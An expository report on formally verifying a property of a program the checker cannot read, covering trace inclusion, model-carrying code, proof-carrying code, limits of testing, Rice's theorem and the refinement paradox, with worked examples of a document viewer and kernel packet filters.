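# Verifying a property of a hidden program from a small formal model or proof

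## What has to be shown, and why running the program is not enough

Program verification uses mathematical argument, instead of trial runs, to establish that a program does what its specification requires. In the textbook case, one person has both the program and the specification and looks for a proof that the program meets the specification. This report covers a case with two parties. A supplier has a program and either runs it or ships it in a form that is very hard to read. A checker needs to know that the program has a certain property before installing it, licensing it or trading with it. The checker inspects something much smaller that the supplier provides, such as a formal model of the program's behaviour or a proof about it, and never studies the program itself. Cryptographers call the supplier the prover and the checker the verifier.

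One reason to verify a program without seeing it is to protect the supplier's intellectual property. In *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking*, Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026) point out that traditional verification algorithms need a description of the system, so a regulator who asks for proof of compliance is in effect asking for that property as well. They propose using a zero-knowledge proof, a protocol that convinces the checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

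The other reason is that the checker could do little with the program even with a copy of it. *Model-Carrying Code* (Sekar, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2003) considers people who download software from unknown sources. They receive binary code, but the automatic analyses that could vet a program are effective, in practice, only on source code. Sekar and colleagues therefore proposed that the producer, who has the source, extract a compact model of the program's security-relevant behaviour and send it with the binary. Users can then compare the model with their own security policy without disclosing that policy to a producer they distrust.

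### Traces and properties

A trace is the sequence of observable events in one run of a program, for some choice of which events count as observable. Sekar and colleagues chose system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or a network connection, because on a modern machine every security-related action must eventually go through them. Write A for the hidden program and B(A) for the set of all traces it can produce. A property P is also a set of traces, B(P), which contains the traces the checker is willing to accept. The program has the property when B(A) ⊆ B(P), meaning that P allows every trace that A can produce.

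Suppose P is the requirement that a document viewer never opens a network connection after it has read a file from the user's private folder. If even one possible run reads a private letter and then contacts a server, its trace is in B(A) but not in B(P), and the claim is false no matter how many other runs satisfy P.

This requirement is a safety property, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. A liveness property means that something good eventually happens, for instance that the viewer eventually displays every document the user asks for. Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined both terms precisely in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, in which a program that stops repeats its last state. P is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning that cannot be continued into a run that satisfies P. P is a liveness property if every finite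 beginning can be continued into a run that satisfies P. Many ordinary requirements are neither, but Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "stop with the right answer" is the intersection of the safety property "never stop with a wrong answer" and the liveness property "stop".

A checker who can only watch the program can refute a safety property from a finite observation that records the bad event, but cannot refute a liveness property this way, because the good event may still happen later. Watching some runs proves neither kind of property for the whole program, because B(A) also contains the runs that nobody watched.

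Some requirements do not fit the scheme because no single trace can violate them. For example, checking that the viewer's network traffic reveals nothing about the contents of the letter requires comparing the traces for different letters. Sekar and colleagues leave out information flow and covert channels because they consider enforcement there impossible or impractical.

### The argument in two inclusions

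A model M is a small formal description of the program's behaviour, typically a state diagram whose paths spell out possible sequences of events. B(M) is the set of traces that M allows. Sekar and colleagues divide the claim about the program into two claims that pass through the model:

- Policy satisfaction: B(M) ⊆ B(P). Every trace the model allows is one that the property allows.
- Model safety: B(A) ⊆ B(M). Every trace the program can produce is one that the model allows.

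Model safety and policy satisfaction together imply B(A) ⊆ B(P). By model safety, M allows every trace that A can produce, and by policy satisfaction, P allows every trace that M allows. Policy satisfaction does not involve A, so the checker can determine whether it holds without seeing the program.

M may allow any number of traces that A never produces, and the conclusion still follows, but the extra traces can cause false alarms. If B(M) is not contained in B(P), the checker learns only that the model allows a bad trace, which the program may or may not be able to produce. A model that allows every trace makes model safety trivial, but it is useless because it fails every property worth checking. If a supplier instead offers P itself as the model, policy satisfaction is trivial and the whole difficulty lies in model safety. A useful model allows enough extra traces to stay small but still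 excludes the bad ones.

Leaving traces out is a different kind of error, because if A can produce even one trace that M omits, the argument gives no assurance about that trace. Sekar and colleagues name two possible causes, malice by the producer and mistakes in the tool that extracts the model, but the logic is the same in either case.

The supplier may also hand over a certificate, a compact, machine-checkable object whose validity implies that the property holds. Berrang and colleagues require certificates to be sound, meaning that no valid certificate exists for a system that lacks the property, and to be checkable in polynomial time. They warn against confusing this soundness with that of the surrounding cryptographic protocol, which means that a cheating supplier has at most a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted.

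Whatever the supplier hands over, the checker must still trust some things. The trusted base is everything that must be correct or honest for an accepted check to establish the property, including the checking software and the machine it runs on. A smaller trusted base is better, and it can be surprisingly small. *A Sound Framework for Untrusted Verification-Condition Generators* (Necula and Schneck, 2003) describes a design in which the untrusted supplier also provides most of the verifying software, and the checker has to trust only a small part of that software.

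### What clean runs establish

The obvious alternative to a formal model or proof is to run the program many times and observe what it does. Suppose each run fails independently with the same probability p. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* gives the chance of at least one failure in n runs as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If none of the n runs fails, the largest p compatible with that result at the 95% level solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Since −ln 0.05 is very nearly 3, p ≈ 3/n.

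Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death. For a program, 3,000 clean runs put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.1%. Lowering the bound to one in a billion takes three billion clean runs.

Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software that controls aircraft or reactors, where the requirement can be a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. That corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Testing one copy until its first failure would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies side by side would still take 114 years. The time depends partly on how quickly inputs can be tested. They calculated that a system that receives one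 input a day would need about 1.3 years of testing at a tenth of a second per input. But a flight controller, where the requirement is strictest, takes ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed would save no time.

When the program is hidden, how the test inputs are chosen matters more than how many there are, because the bound of 3/n holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. Suppose the viewer misbehaves only when one 64-bit field in a document holds one particular value. A random document has that value with probability 2⁻⁶⁴, about 5 in 10²⁰, so three thousand runs have a chance of less than 2 in 10¹⁶ of finding the fault. Trying every value at a billion runs a second would take about 585 years. The failure rate on random documents is far below the 0.1% bound given by the rule of three, but anyone who knows the value, including a supplier who planted the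 fault, can trigger it at will.

Testing is harder when the program has memory, because the order of the inputs also matters. In *Black Box Checking*, Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis studied how to check a property of a finite-state machine whose inner structure is unknown. Because nobody can effectively check a completely hidden structure, they assume that the tester can reset the machine and knows both an upper bound s on the number of states and the list of k input symbols. They also assume that the machine always reacts in the same way to the same inputs. Even then, the tester needs at least on the order of k^(s−1) inputs in the worst case.

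The proof uses a machine that works like a combination lock. It accepts every input until a particular sequence of s − 1 symbols arrives in unbroken order, and then it stops working. Suppose a tester tries fewer than k^(s−1) inputs on a machine that accepts everything, and declares it free of this fault. Some sequence of s − 1 symbols never occurred in the test, and a lock set to that sequence would have given the same responses. With ten symbols and only eleven states, ruling out the fault takes at least ten billion inputs.

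These are worst cases, and testers do find many faults. Where exhaustive testing is possible, it amounts to a proof. For example, a program without memory that takes a 16-bit input has 65,536 cases, and a tester can run them all. Otherwise, passed tests are evidence about the inputs tried and others drawn like them, and a supplier who wants to hide a behavior can make it occur only on other inputs.

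### Rice's theorem, and why a proof can still change hands

Analysing a program's text instead of running it does not solve the problem in general. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property. This result applies to any property that depends only on what a program does, not on how its text is written, and that some programs have and others lack.

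A special case shows how the proof works. Suppose a tool could determine whether any given program ever opens a network connection. For any program Q and input x, we could write a program T that first runs Q on x without network access and then opens a connection. T opens a connection exactly when Q halts on x. The tool's result for T would therefore reveal whether Q halts on x, but Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for all Q and x. The same construction works for other properties, except that T's last step imitates a program whose result differs from that of a program that runs forever and does nothing.

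The theorem does not strictly apply to computers with finite memory, since exhaustive search would settle any such question about them. However, this search is usually impractical. The survey article *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* notes that a program with m concurrent components of two states each can have 2ᵐ states to search.

Rice's theorem concerns a single tool that has to be right about every program. The supplier needs only one proof about one program, and can write the program so that a proof is easy to find. The checker's tool only has to confirm that each step of the supplied proof follows, so it always finishes.

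Checking a certificate can also take much less work than finding one. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* illustrates this with sorting. It is easy to check that the output list is in order, but confirming that it contains exactly the same items as the input is about as hard as sorting them again. If the sorting program also outputs a table of each item's position in the original list, a single pass over the table is enough to confirm this. That certificate covers one run, whereas a certificate for P has to cover every run, but the work is divided between producer and checker in the same way. In *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula applied this division to whole programs. The untrusted producer attaches a safety proof to the code, and the receiving machine validates it quickly, without using cryptography or consulting anyone else.

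The supplier has to do the work this requires. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* cites a 1,000-line compiler optimisation whose proof in the proof assistant Coq ran to 10,000 lines and took more than a person-year of expert effort, and describes such numbers as typical. Some programs that have the property also have no certificate. If every program that never opens a connection had a certificate that a sound checking tool accepts, one could alternate between running a program step by step and trying every possible certificate in turn. Eventually either a connection or a valid certificate would turn up, which would decide the property for every program, and Rice's theorem rules that out. Certificates therefore cannot be both sound and complete for all programs. Berrang and colleagues give up completeness, so if a supplier produces no certificate, one cannot conclude that the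 program lacks the property.

### Four questions for the checker

A checker who receives a model, or a certificate instead, needs a good answer to each of four questions.

1. Does the model have the property? This is the inclusion B(M) ⊆ B(P). Both M and P are small formal objects, and where the checker holds both of them a tool can do the work.

2. Does the program stay within the model? This is B(A) ⊆ B(M), and it is harder because it concerns the part the checker cannot read. Sekar and colleagues consider a proof possible in principle but too difficult for binary code, so they watch the program as it runs and stop it when it departs from M.

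3. Is this program the one that runs? A supplier can prove a true statement about one program and then run another. A cryptographic commitment, a short value that fixes hidden data without revealing it, can tie the proof to one particular program. Something else has to tie the running machine to that commitment.

4. Does the property say what the checker cares about? The document viewer could read a private letter, copy it into a public folder, and leave a second program to send it off. The viewer has then opened no connection after reading the letter, both inclusions can hold, and the letter has left the machine all the same.

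## Checking that the supplied model has the property

The first of the four questions is whether B(M) ⊆ B(P). A checker who has both M and P can answer it with a mechanical search.

### Searching for a forbidden trace

B(M) ⊆ B(P) holds exactly when M allows no trace that P forbids, so the checker can describe the forbidden traces and search M for one of them. It cannot check every trace in B(M) individually, because a model with a loop can allow infinitely many.

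The description is an automaton, a diagram of states joined by arrows labeled with events. It accepts a trace if following the arrows leads to a marked state. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider draws a two-state automaton for the rule that a program must not send a message after reading a file. Reading a file leads from the first state to the second. The second state has no arrow for sending, so the automaton rejects any trace that sends a message from that state. If we add a third state called Violated, make it the only marked state, and draw an arrow to it for the missing event, the new automaton accepts exactly the forbidden traces.

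This works because every run that violates a safety property does so within some finite beginning. Katoen (2019), in *Model Checking*, calls such a beginning a bad prefix, and calls a safety property regular if a finite automaton can recognise its bad prefixes. Some safety properties are not regular. For example, checking "never close more connections than you have opened" requires counting without limit, which a finite automaton cannot do.

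Take the document viewer again, with the property that it never opens a network connection after reading a private file. The automaton for the forbidden traces starts in the state Clean. It moves to Read when the viewer opens a private file, and from Read to Violated when the viewer connects to the network. Every other event leaves its state unchanged. Suppose the supplier's model has four states:

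- Start: the viewer connects to its update server and goes to Online.
- Online: it disconnects and goes to Ready.
- Ready: it opens a public or a private file and goes to Viewing.
- Viewing: it closes the file and goes back to Start.

The checker combines the two diagrams into a product. Each product state pairs a model state with an automaton state, and each event that the model allows updates both at once. According to the lecture notes *Verifying Regular Safety Properties*, the product accepts exactly the traces that both diagrams accept, and a depth-first search can determine whether it accepts any. Here the search looks for a reachable pair that contains Violated.

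| Product state | Event and next product state |
|---|---|
| (Start, Clean) | connect → (Online, Clean) |
| (Online, Clean) | disconnect → (Ready, Clean) |
| (Ready, Clean) | open public file → (Viewing, Clean); open private file → (Viewing, Read) |
| (Viewing, Clean) | close → (Start, Clean) |
| (Viewing, Read) | close → (Start, Read) |
| (Start, Read) | connect → (Online, Violated) |

The search finds a violation after reaching seven of the twelve possible pairs. The violating path is connect, disconnect, open private file, close, connect. The viewer checks for updates again after closing a private letter, so a test that stopped after opening one letter would miss the violation.

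The supplier can repair the program so that it checks for updates only once, at launch. In the new model, closing a file leads from Viewing to Ready instead of Start. A second search reaches six pairs: the four that contain Clean, plus (Viewing, Read) and (Ready, Read). From the last two, the viewer can only close and open files, so no path leads to Violated. The supplier has to change the program as well as the diagram, because if it redraws the arrow but ships the old viewer, policy satisfaction holds but model safety fails.

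Alternatively, the checker can relax the property, for instance by allowing connections to the update server at any time. The original model then passes, because none of the eight reachable pairs is Violated. But the viewer behaves as before, so this makes sense only if the checker would trust whoever runs that server with private letters.

Sekar and colleagues expect users to adjust their policies in this way. Their example is a program that downloads descriptions of known attacks from a server and then looks for them in a web server's log. Checking showed that the program violated a ban on all network access and file writing, because it opened a socket (an endpoint for network communication) and wrote a results file in the temporary directory. They relaxed the policy to allow writing in that directory and network access before the program reads a sensitive file. However, the automaton for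 the relaxed policy reacts only when a program opens a new socket, and the example program still has its old socket open when it opens the log. A variant that sent the log through the old socket would therefore satisfy the relaxed policy.

The search took between 0.7 and 1.8 milliseconds for three real programs, whose models had 125 to 283 states. The verifier is about 300 lines of code.

A liveness property needs a different search, because no finite path can violate it. An infinite run through finitely many states must keep returning to some state. So if a run can avoid the required event forever, the model contains a reachable loop without that event, and the checker looks for such a loop. For example, the repaired viewer does not have the property "the viewer eventually checks for updates a second time", because it can alternate between Ready and Viewing forever.

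### Certificates that replace the search

A search that visits every reachable state never finishes if a number in the model can grow without limit. The supplier can instead provide a certificate that the checker verifies by looking at single steps. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) explain in *Hyperproperties* that invariance arguments prove safety properties and well-foundedness arguments prove liveness properties.

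For a safety property, the certificate is an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that contains every starting state, contains no bad state, and has no step leading out of it. Every run therefore stays inside the set and never reaches a bad state.

Suppose a counter x starts at 0, each step either adds 4 or subtracts 6, and the claim is that x never equals 7. The even numbers are an inductive invariant. They include 0 but not 7, and adding 4 or subtracting 6 keeps an even number even. These few checks prove the claim for every run, even though there are infinitely many. The claim "x is not 7" also holds throughout every run, but it is not an inductive invariant, because x = 3 satisfies it and a single step leads from 3 to 7. The counter never reaches 3, but the claim alone does not exclude it. The supplier has to find a set that excludes such states.

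In the repaired viewer, the automaton is always in Clean or Read, and it is in Read only when the viewer is in Ready or Viewing. This is an inductive invariant of the product, so the checker can confirm it by going through the arrows once, in any order.

For liveness, the certificate is a ranking function, which assigns a natural number to each state so that every step before the good event lowers the number. A natural number can fall only finitely many times, so the good event must happen.

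Suppose the viewer prints a queue of documents of at most 100 pages each. Let d be the number of documents waiting and p the number of pages left in the current one. While p is above 0, each step prints a page and lowers p by 1. When p is 0, a step takes the next document from the queue, which lowers d by 1 and sets p to the length of that document. V = 101d + p works as a ranking function because it falls at every step. Printing a page lowers V by 1, and taking a new document lowers it by 101 and raises it by at most 100. Neither d nor p works alone, because d stays the same while pages print and p can jump from 0 to 100. With three documents waiting and p = 0, V is 303, so the viewer finishes within 303 steps.

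The values must come from an ordering in which no sequence can fall forever. A function that takes the values 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on falls at every step, but that doesn't prove that the program finishes. The example also assumes that nobody adds documents during printing. If users can keep adding them, V can rise, and the viewer may never finish.

### What carries over from the model to the program

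If M has the property and A stays within M, whether A also has it depends on the form of the claim.

A claim that something holds on every run carries over from the model to the program, because the two inclusions together give B(A) ⊆ B(P). In *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000) prove this for a whole logic of such claims, provided the model never merges a state where a basic statement in the claim is true with one where it is false.

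Liveness properties also carry over, but they make model safety harder to achieve. If A can freeze halfway through a document, B(A) contains a trace in which that state repeats forever, and M must allow this trace too. A model that omits it may satisfy "the viewer eventually displays every document" even though the program does not.

A claim that the program can do something may be true of the model M but false of the program A. For example, the viewer's model allows the viewer to open private files. Suppose A refuses every private file and otherwise behaves as the model describes. All its traces are in B(M), so model safety holds, but A cannot open a private file.

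Some claims mix the two forms. One example, from *Model Checking, Abstractions and Reductions* (2022), is that a reset can be reached from every state of every run. Suppose A can go from state 1 either to state 2, from which a reset is possible, or to state 3, where it stays forever. If the model M merges states 2 and 3, the merged state has both a loop and an arrow to the reset, so the claim is true of M but false of A, which can never leave state 3. *The Existence of Finite Abstractions for Branching Time Model Checking* (2004) shows that the abstraction methods of its time were inherently incomplete for "can" claims and mixed claims, and proposes a richer kind of model that is complete.

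To establish that A can do X, the checker needs a model that allows only traces A can produce, even if it omits some of them. It may be simpler for the supplier to run the program and show X happening.

Secrecy may not carry over either, even though it sounds like a claim about every run. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system M that holds a secret bit h and outputs 0, 1 or h, chosen nondeterministically. Since 0 and 1 are both possible whatever h is, the set of possible outputs does not depend on h. Let A be a program that always outputs h. M allows everything A does, so B(A) ⊆ B(M), yet A reveals h every time. Computer scientists call this the refinement paradox, because a system that keeps only some of another's behaviours is a refinement of it. A dishonest supplier could exploit it by offering M and running A, and no test of model safety would detect the leak.

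Schneider explains that removing runs from a system never breaks a safety property but can break secrecy, because whether one run leaks information depends on which other runs are possible. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on the whole set of runs a hyperproperty. Another of their examples is a limit of one second on the mean response time over all runs. Suppose the model M allows one run with a response time of 0.2 seconds and one with 1.4 seconds, so the mean is 0.8. A program that produces only the slow run does only what M allows but exceeds the limit.

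A hyperproperty does carry over if removing traces can never break it. One example is observational determinism, which Clarkson and Schneider discuss. It requires that any two runs that look alike to an outside observer at the start continue to look alike, whatever the secrets are. The checker would reject the system that outputs 0, 1 or h, because the same start can lead to different outputs. Two runs are enough to show a violation, so the checker can combine M with a copy of M and search the product for a reachable pair of states that look different to the observer. However, this test also rejects models whose visible random choices have nothing to do with any secret.

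As another remedy, Mantel (2001) proposed restricted forms of refinement that preserve secrecy. Guanciale, Baumann and colleagues (2022), in *A Case Study in Information Flow Refinement for Low Level Systems*, study a separation kernel, the part of an operating system that keeps programs apart. They allow for the possibility that a variable added in the implementation opens a side channel absent from the abstract description. These methods relate the program to its model in detail, so the supplier would have to apply them when the program is hidden.

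### Choosing the size of the model

A coarse model discloses less about the program and is faster to check, but its extra traces cause more false alarms. *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking* (Grumberg, 2022) distinguishes weak preservation from strong preservation. With weak preservation, a property that holds in the model also holds in the program. Strong preservation also guarantees the converse, which rules out false alarms, but the model must keep every distinction that matters to the property.

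Suppliers can make a model coarser by merging states. Clarke and colleagues draw an arrow between two merged states whenever the program has a step from some member of the first to some member of the second. In one of their examples, a traffic light goes from red to green to yellow and back to red, and the model merges green and yellow into one state, "go". The step from green to yellow becomes an arrow from "go" to itself, so the model allows the light to stay at "go" forever. The check therefore reports a violation of "the light always turns red again", although the real light has this property.

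The same thing can happen with the repaired viewer. Suppose the supplier wants to disclose as little as possible and merges Start and Ready into one state, Idle. From Idle, the viewer can connect or open a file, and it returns to Idle after disconnecting or closing the file. The checker now finds a forbidden path in which the viewer opens a private file, closes it, and then connects.

To test the alarm, the supplier follows this path in the real program and notes which states the program could be in after each event. The program begins in Start, where it can only connect, so no possible state remains after the path's first event and the alarm is false. It arose because the model merges Start and Ready into Idle, and the program can open files in Ready but not in Start. When the supplier splits Idle into Start and Ready again, the forbidden path disappears and the check succeeds.

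Clarke and colleagues automated this process. In one example, they merge twelve states into four blocks of three, and the check reports a path that goes through the blocks in order. Following the path in the program gives the possible states {1, 2, 3}, then {4, 5, 6}, then only {9}, and then none. State 9 is a dead end, and the arrow into the last block comes from state 7, which the program cannot reach. Any split of the third block that separates 7 from 9 removes the false alarm, and state 8 can go on either side. Finding the split that adds the fewest states is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known, and they use an approximate one. They tried the process on a Fujitsu multimedia processor design with about 500 registers, which two leading model checkers had failed to verify. After three refinements, they found a previously unknown bug.

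The process always ends for a finite program, at the latest when every block contains a single state, but it may not end for software in general. *Counterexample Guided Abstraction Refinement Via Program Execution*, by Kroening, Groce and Clarke, also tests alarms by running the program on inputs taken from the model's violating path. In one example, a program stores its input in a space for 100 characters without checking the length. The input taken from the model's path is one character longer each time, until the program tries to write past the end of the space. A run that ends in the violation proves that the alarm was genuine, but a run that leaves the path shows only that those inputs were harmless.

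All of this requires access to the program, which the checker lacks, and the checker has little reason to trust the supplier's assurance that an alarm is false. The checker can instead ask for a more detailed model and search again. Both sides then lose some privacy, because the supplier discloses more about the program, and the checker discloses part of its policy if it reports the violating path.

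A checker could get a smaller model by disclosing its whole policy in advance. Nejati, Gurfinkel and Chechik point out in *Stuttering Abstraction for Model Checking* that a model can be smaller when it has fewer properties to preserve. Producers in the scheme of Sekar and colleagues do not know their users' policies, so a single model has to serve almost all of those policies.

A supplier can also reduce false alarms by leaving out traces that never occurred in testing. Sekar and colleagues built their models from recorded test runs. This avoids impossible traces but can miss real ones, in which case model safety fails.

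## Tying the model to code that is delivered but hard to read

Checking M against P achieves little if the program can do something that M omits. Two classic methods address this when the supplier delivers the program as a binary, which the checker can run but can hardly read. Model-carrying code stops the program whenever it departs from M. In proof-carrying code, the supplier proves that the binary itself satisfies P, so M isn't needed.

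### Learning a model from test runs

A sound analysis of the source code would produce a model that omits nothing. Sekar and colleagues were working on such a tool but did not consider it mature enough to describe, so they used recorded test runs instead.

A recording lists the system calls in one run. Turning such lists into a state diagram is hard because a list like a, b, c, d, a does not show whether the program was in the same state at both a's. Sekar and colleagues therefore record which place in the program made each call. Each place becomes a state, and the tool draws an arrow from each call's place to the next call's place. Programs usually make system calls through shared libraries, where all calls of one kind come from the same place, so the tool follows the chain of function calls back to the program's own code and uses that place instead.

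Two recorded runs cover every possible step from one call to the next in the sample program, which has eleven lines, a loop and two branches. One run skips the loop, and the other goes round it twice and takes different branches each time. The resulting model allows runs of any length, including combinations of branches that neither recording contains.

The order of calls is not enough to check most policies. A call that reads from a file identifies it only by a descriptor, a number the operating system assigned when the program opened the file. To show which file the program reads, the model has to connect the read to the call that opened the file. Sekar and colleagues use extended finite-state automata, which are state diagrams with added variables. One arrow can store a value from an event, and another can require a later event to have the same value. In the previous section's model of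 the log-analysing program, the arrow for opening the web server's log stores the descriptor, and the arrows for reading require the same descriptor.

Recordings can contain up to ten million calls, too many to compare every pair, so the tool compares only values of the same kind, such as descriptors with descriptors. The tool keeps a connection only if that connection holds every time, so additional runs can only remove connections. When an arrow has too many file names, the tool replaces them with their common prefix, such as "/tmp/".

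### Choosing a policy with the model in hand

The checker's policy is also an extended automaton. One example policy allows a program to delete only files that it created. The automaton keeps a list of created files and moves to its violation state when the program deletes a file that is not on the list. An ordinary finite automaton could not do this, because the number of possible file names is unlimited.

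Variables complicate the product search because the tool must determine whether the conditions on two arrows can both hold. No algorithm can do this for arbitrary arithmetic. The tool resolves conditions of the form x = y and x ≠ y, and treats any other condition as satisfiable if it cannot evaluate it. This can cause false alarms but not missed violations.

The checker could enforce P directly, without a model, but a model lets the user learn of conflicts in advance. When Sekar and colleagues checked http-analyze, a web log analyser, their tool summarised all the violations in two lines: the program creates two directories, and it writes an index page and files in those directories. A simple monitor without a model would have interrupted the user almost 100 times, once per file. A smarter one that asked for access to a whole directory after three violations would have interrupted seven times.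 In the researchers' experience, users give up after about three such prompts and either discard the program or click "yes to all".

The other two programs they tested were easier. The PDF viewer xpdf satisfied a standard policy that restricted network connections and banned overwriting files, running other programs and creating files outside the temporary directory. The instant messenger Gaim violated a ban on all file access but passed once the policy allowed access to two items in the user's home directory.

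### Enforcing the model while the program runs

Once the model satisfies the policy, a module in the operating system's kernel intercepts every system call. The module finds the place in the program that made the call and looks for a matching arrow in the model. If no arrow matches, or if the arguments do not fit, it terminates the program.

Enforcement ensures that the program and the monitor together produce only traces in B(M), even if the supplier lied about the program. It does not prove that B(A) ⊆ B(M). For example, it does not find the document viewer's fault, which only one value of a 64-bit field triggers, in advance. But if the fault leads to a system call outside M, the monitor stops the viewer at that call. If the fault leads only to sequences of calls that M allows, P allows them too.

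| Program | Size (KB) | Model states | Arrows | Argument relationships | Checking time | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xpdf | 906 | 125 | 455 | 305 | 1.0 ms | 30% |
| Gaim | 3,173 | 283 | 937 | 432 | 1.8 ms | 21% |
| http-analyze | 333 | 158 | 391 | 247 | 0.7 ms | 2.4% |

Interception alone slowed the programs by at most 2%. Most of the remaining slowdown came from following the function calls back to the program's own code, often through ten or more levels. The log analyser slowed down least because it makes few system calls. Sekar and colleagues thought tuning could at least halve these overheads.

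They enforce the model instead of the policy because the model is stricter. Suppose a program adds preview pictures to image files, so the policy has to let it modify those files. If an attacker takes over the program and makes it delete the images, the policy may not stop it, but the model probably will, because the program never deleted images in the test runs.

### Why enforcement is limited to safety properties

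A monitor sees only the run so far and can respond only by stopping the program. This is enough to enforce a safety property, because the monitor can stop the program just before the first bad event. A monitor cannot enforce a liveness property, such as the viewer eventually displaying a document, because stopping the viewer early prevents the display. It also cannot enforce limits on information flow, because those limits depend on other possible runs.

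The monitor must also be able to intercept the relevant events. System calls pass through the kernel, but ordinary reads and writes to memory do not. Watching system calls therefore does not stop untrusted code that runs inside the kernel from overwriting the kernel's data.

If the monitor stops a program, the user may lose work and may have to delete temporary files or undo half-finished changes, even when P holds throughout. Suppose a program moves a file by deleting the original and then writing a copy from memory. If the monitor stops it between the two steps, the file is gone, although every event up to that point was allowed. Someone may also be able to trigger a stop deliberately by sending a non-malicious program unusual input that leads to behavior the supplier never tested.

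The monitor cannot distinguish a supplier's lie from inadequate testing, so it has to stop the program in both cases. Sekar and colleagues expect stops to be rare because most software is benign and suppliers usually test it well. They give no measurements of how often a program's behavior departs from a learned model in ordinary use, which a checker would need to estimate how disruptive these stops would be.

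They also point out that a supplier could send a proof of model safety along with the model. The checker would then need no monitor. They suggest that the approach could extend to liveness and information flow. It can extend to liveness if M accounts for runs in which the program stalls. For information flow, a proof that B(A) ⊆ B(M) is not enough, because of the refinement paradox.

### Proof-carrying code on seven instructions

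*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) deals with untrusted code that runs inside the kernel. The kernel is the checker, and it publishes a safety policy with three parts. The precondition is what the kernel guarantees when it starts the code. The verification-condition generator turns any program into a logical formula which, if true, implies that the program is safe. The proof rules determine what counts as a proof of that formula.

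In their example, the kernel keeps a table with an entry for each user process. Each entry has two eight-byte words, a tag followed by a data word. A user may install code that reads both words of the user's own entry and, only if the tag is not zero, changes the data word. The code may not access any other memory.

The kernel places the address of the tag in register r0 before it starts the code. Write rd(a) for "the code may read address a", wr(a) for "the code may write to address a", and mem[a] for the contents of address a. The precondition is then:

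- rd(r0) and rd(r0 + 8);
- if mem[r0] ≠ 0, then wr(r0 + 8);
- r0 holds a valid 64-bit value.

The user's program adds 1 to the data word if the tag allows it. The generator starts at the last instruction and works backwards. For each instruction, it computes what must be true just before that instruction for the rest of the program to be safe.

| Instruction | Effect | What must be true before it |
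|---|---|---|
| 7 | return to the kernel | nothing |
| 6 | write r0 to address r1 | wr(r1) |
| 5 | go to 7 if r2 = 0 | if r2 ≠ 0, then wr(r1) |
| 4 | add 1 to r0 | the same as for 5 |
| 3 | load mem[r1 − 8] into r2 | rd(r1 − 8); if mem[r1 − 8] ≠ 0, then wr(r1) |
| 2 | load mem[r0 + 8] into r0 | rd(r0 + 8), and the same as for 3 |
| 1 | set r1 to r0 + 8 | rd(r0 + 8); rd(r0 + 8 − 8); if mem[r0 + 8 − 8] ≠ 0, then wr(r0 + 8) |

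Each memory access adds a requirement. When an instruction changes a register, the register's new value replaces its name in the conditions below that instruction. For example, instruction 3 replaces r2 with mem[r1 − 8], and instruction 1 replaces r1 with r0 + 8.

The supplier must prove that the precondition implies the conditions for instruction 1. The precondition contains rd(r0 + 8). By one of the proof rules, r0 + 8 − 8 = r0 for any valid 64-bit value, so rd(r0 + 8 − 8) follows from rd(r0). By the same rule, the last condition is equivalent to "if mem[r0] ≠ 0, then wr(r0 + 8)", which is also in the precondition.

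If a supplier leaves out instruction 5, the code writes regardless of the tag's value. The generator then requires wr(r0 + 8) unconditionally. The precondition guarantees this only for a nonzero tag, so under sound rules no proof exists and the kernel rejects the code.

The kernel computes the formula itself from the binary it received, then checks that the supplied proof proves that formula. If an attacker changes the code on its way to the kernel, the formula will usually change too, and the old proof will not prove the new formula. But if the attacker changes instruction 4 to add 2 instead of 1, the formula stays the same because no condition in the table uses the new value of r0. The kernel therefore accepts the altered program, which still satisfies the safety policy but no longer does what its author intended. Necula and Lee claim only that tampering is either detectable or harmless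 with respect to the policy.

The proofs use the Edinburgh Logical Framework, a formal language in which each formula corresponds to a type and each proof to an expression of that type, so checking a proof means type-checking an expression. The validator is about five pages of C and checked the proof for this example in 1.4 milliseconds. It rejects any incorrect step, so the kernel does not have to trust the program that found the proof.

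### The packet-filter experiments

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that run in the kernel and select which incoming network packets an application receives. Their policy allows a filter to read the packet and to read and write 16 bytes of scratch memory. It permits only forward jumps, so a filter with 47 instructions returns after at most 47 steps. The policy therefore also guarantees termination, which is a liveness property.

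They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language for a 175 MHz DEC Alpha workstation. The sizes below include the proofs.

| Filter accepts | Instructions | Size (bytes) | Validation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| all IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 ms |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 ms |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 ms |

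Their simple theorem prover found a proof in 5 to 10 seconds when it needed no help. At first it sometimes got stuck, and they had to add facts about arithmetic by hand.

They compared the proof-carrying filters with three alternatives on 200,000 recorded packets. The Berkeley Packet Filter, which interprets filters written in a restricted language and checks memory accesses as it runs, was about ten times slower. Filters written in the safe part of the programming language Modula-3 took about twice as long, according to Necula's later summary. The proof-carrying filters ran about 25% faster than filters using software fault isolation, which inserts checks before memory operations in the binary. This last comparison best shows how much run-time checks slow a filter down, because both versions used the same hand-written code. The other two also reflect the difference between hand-written machine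 code and an interpreter or a compiler.

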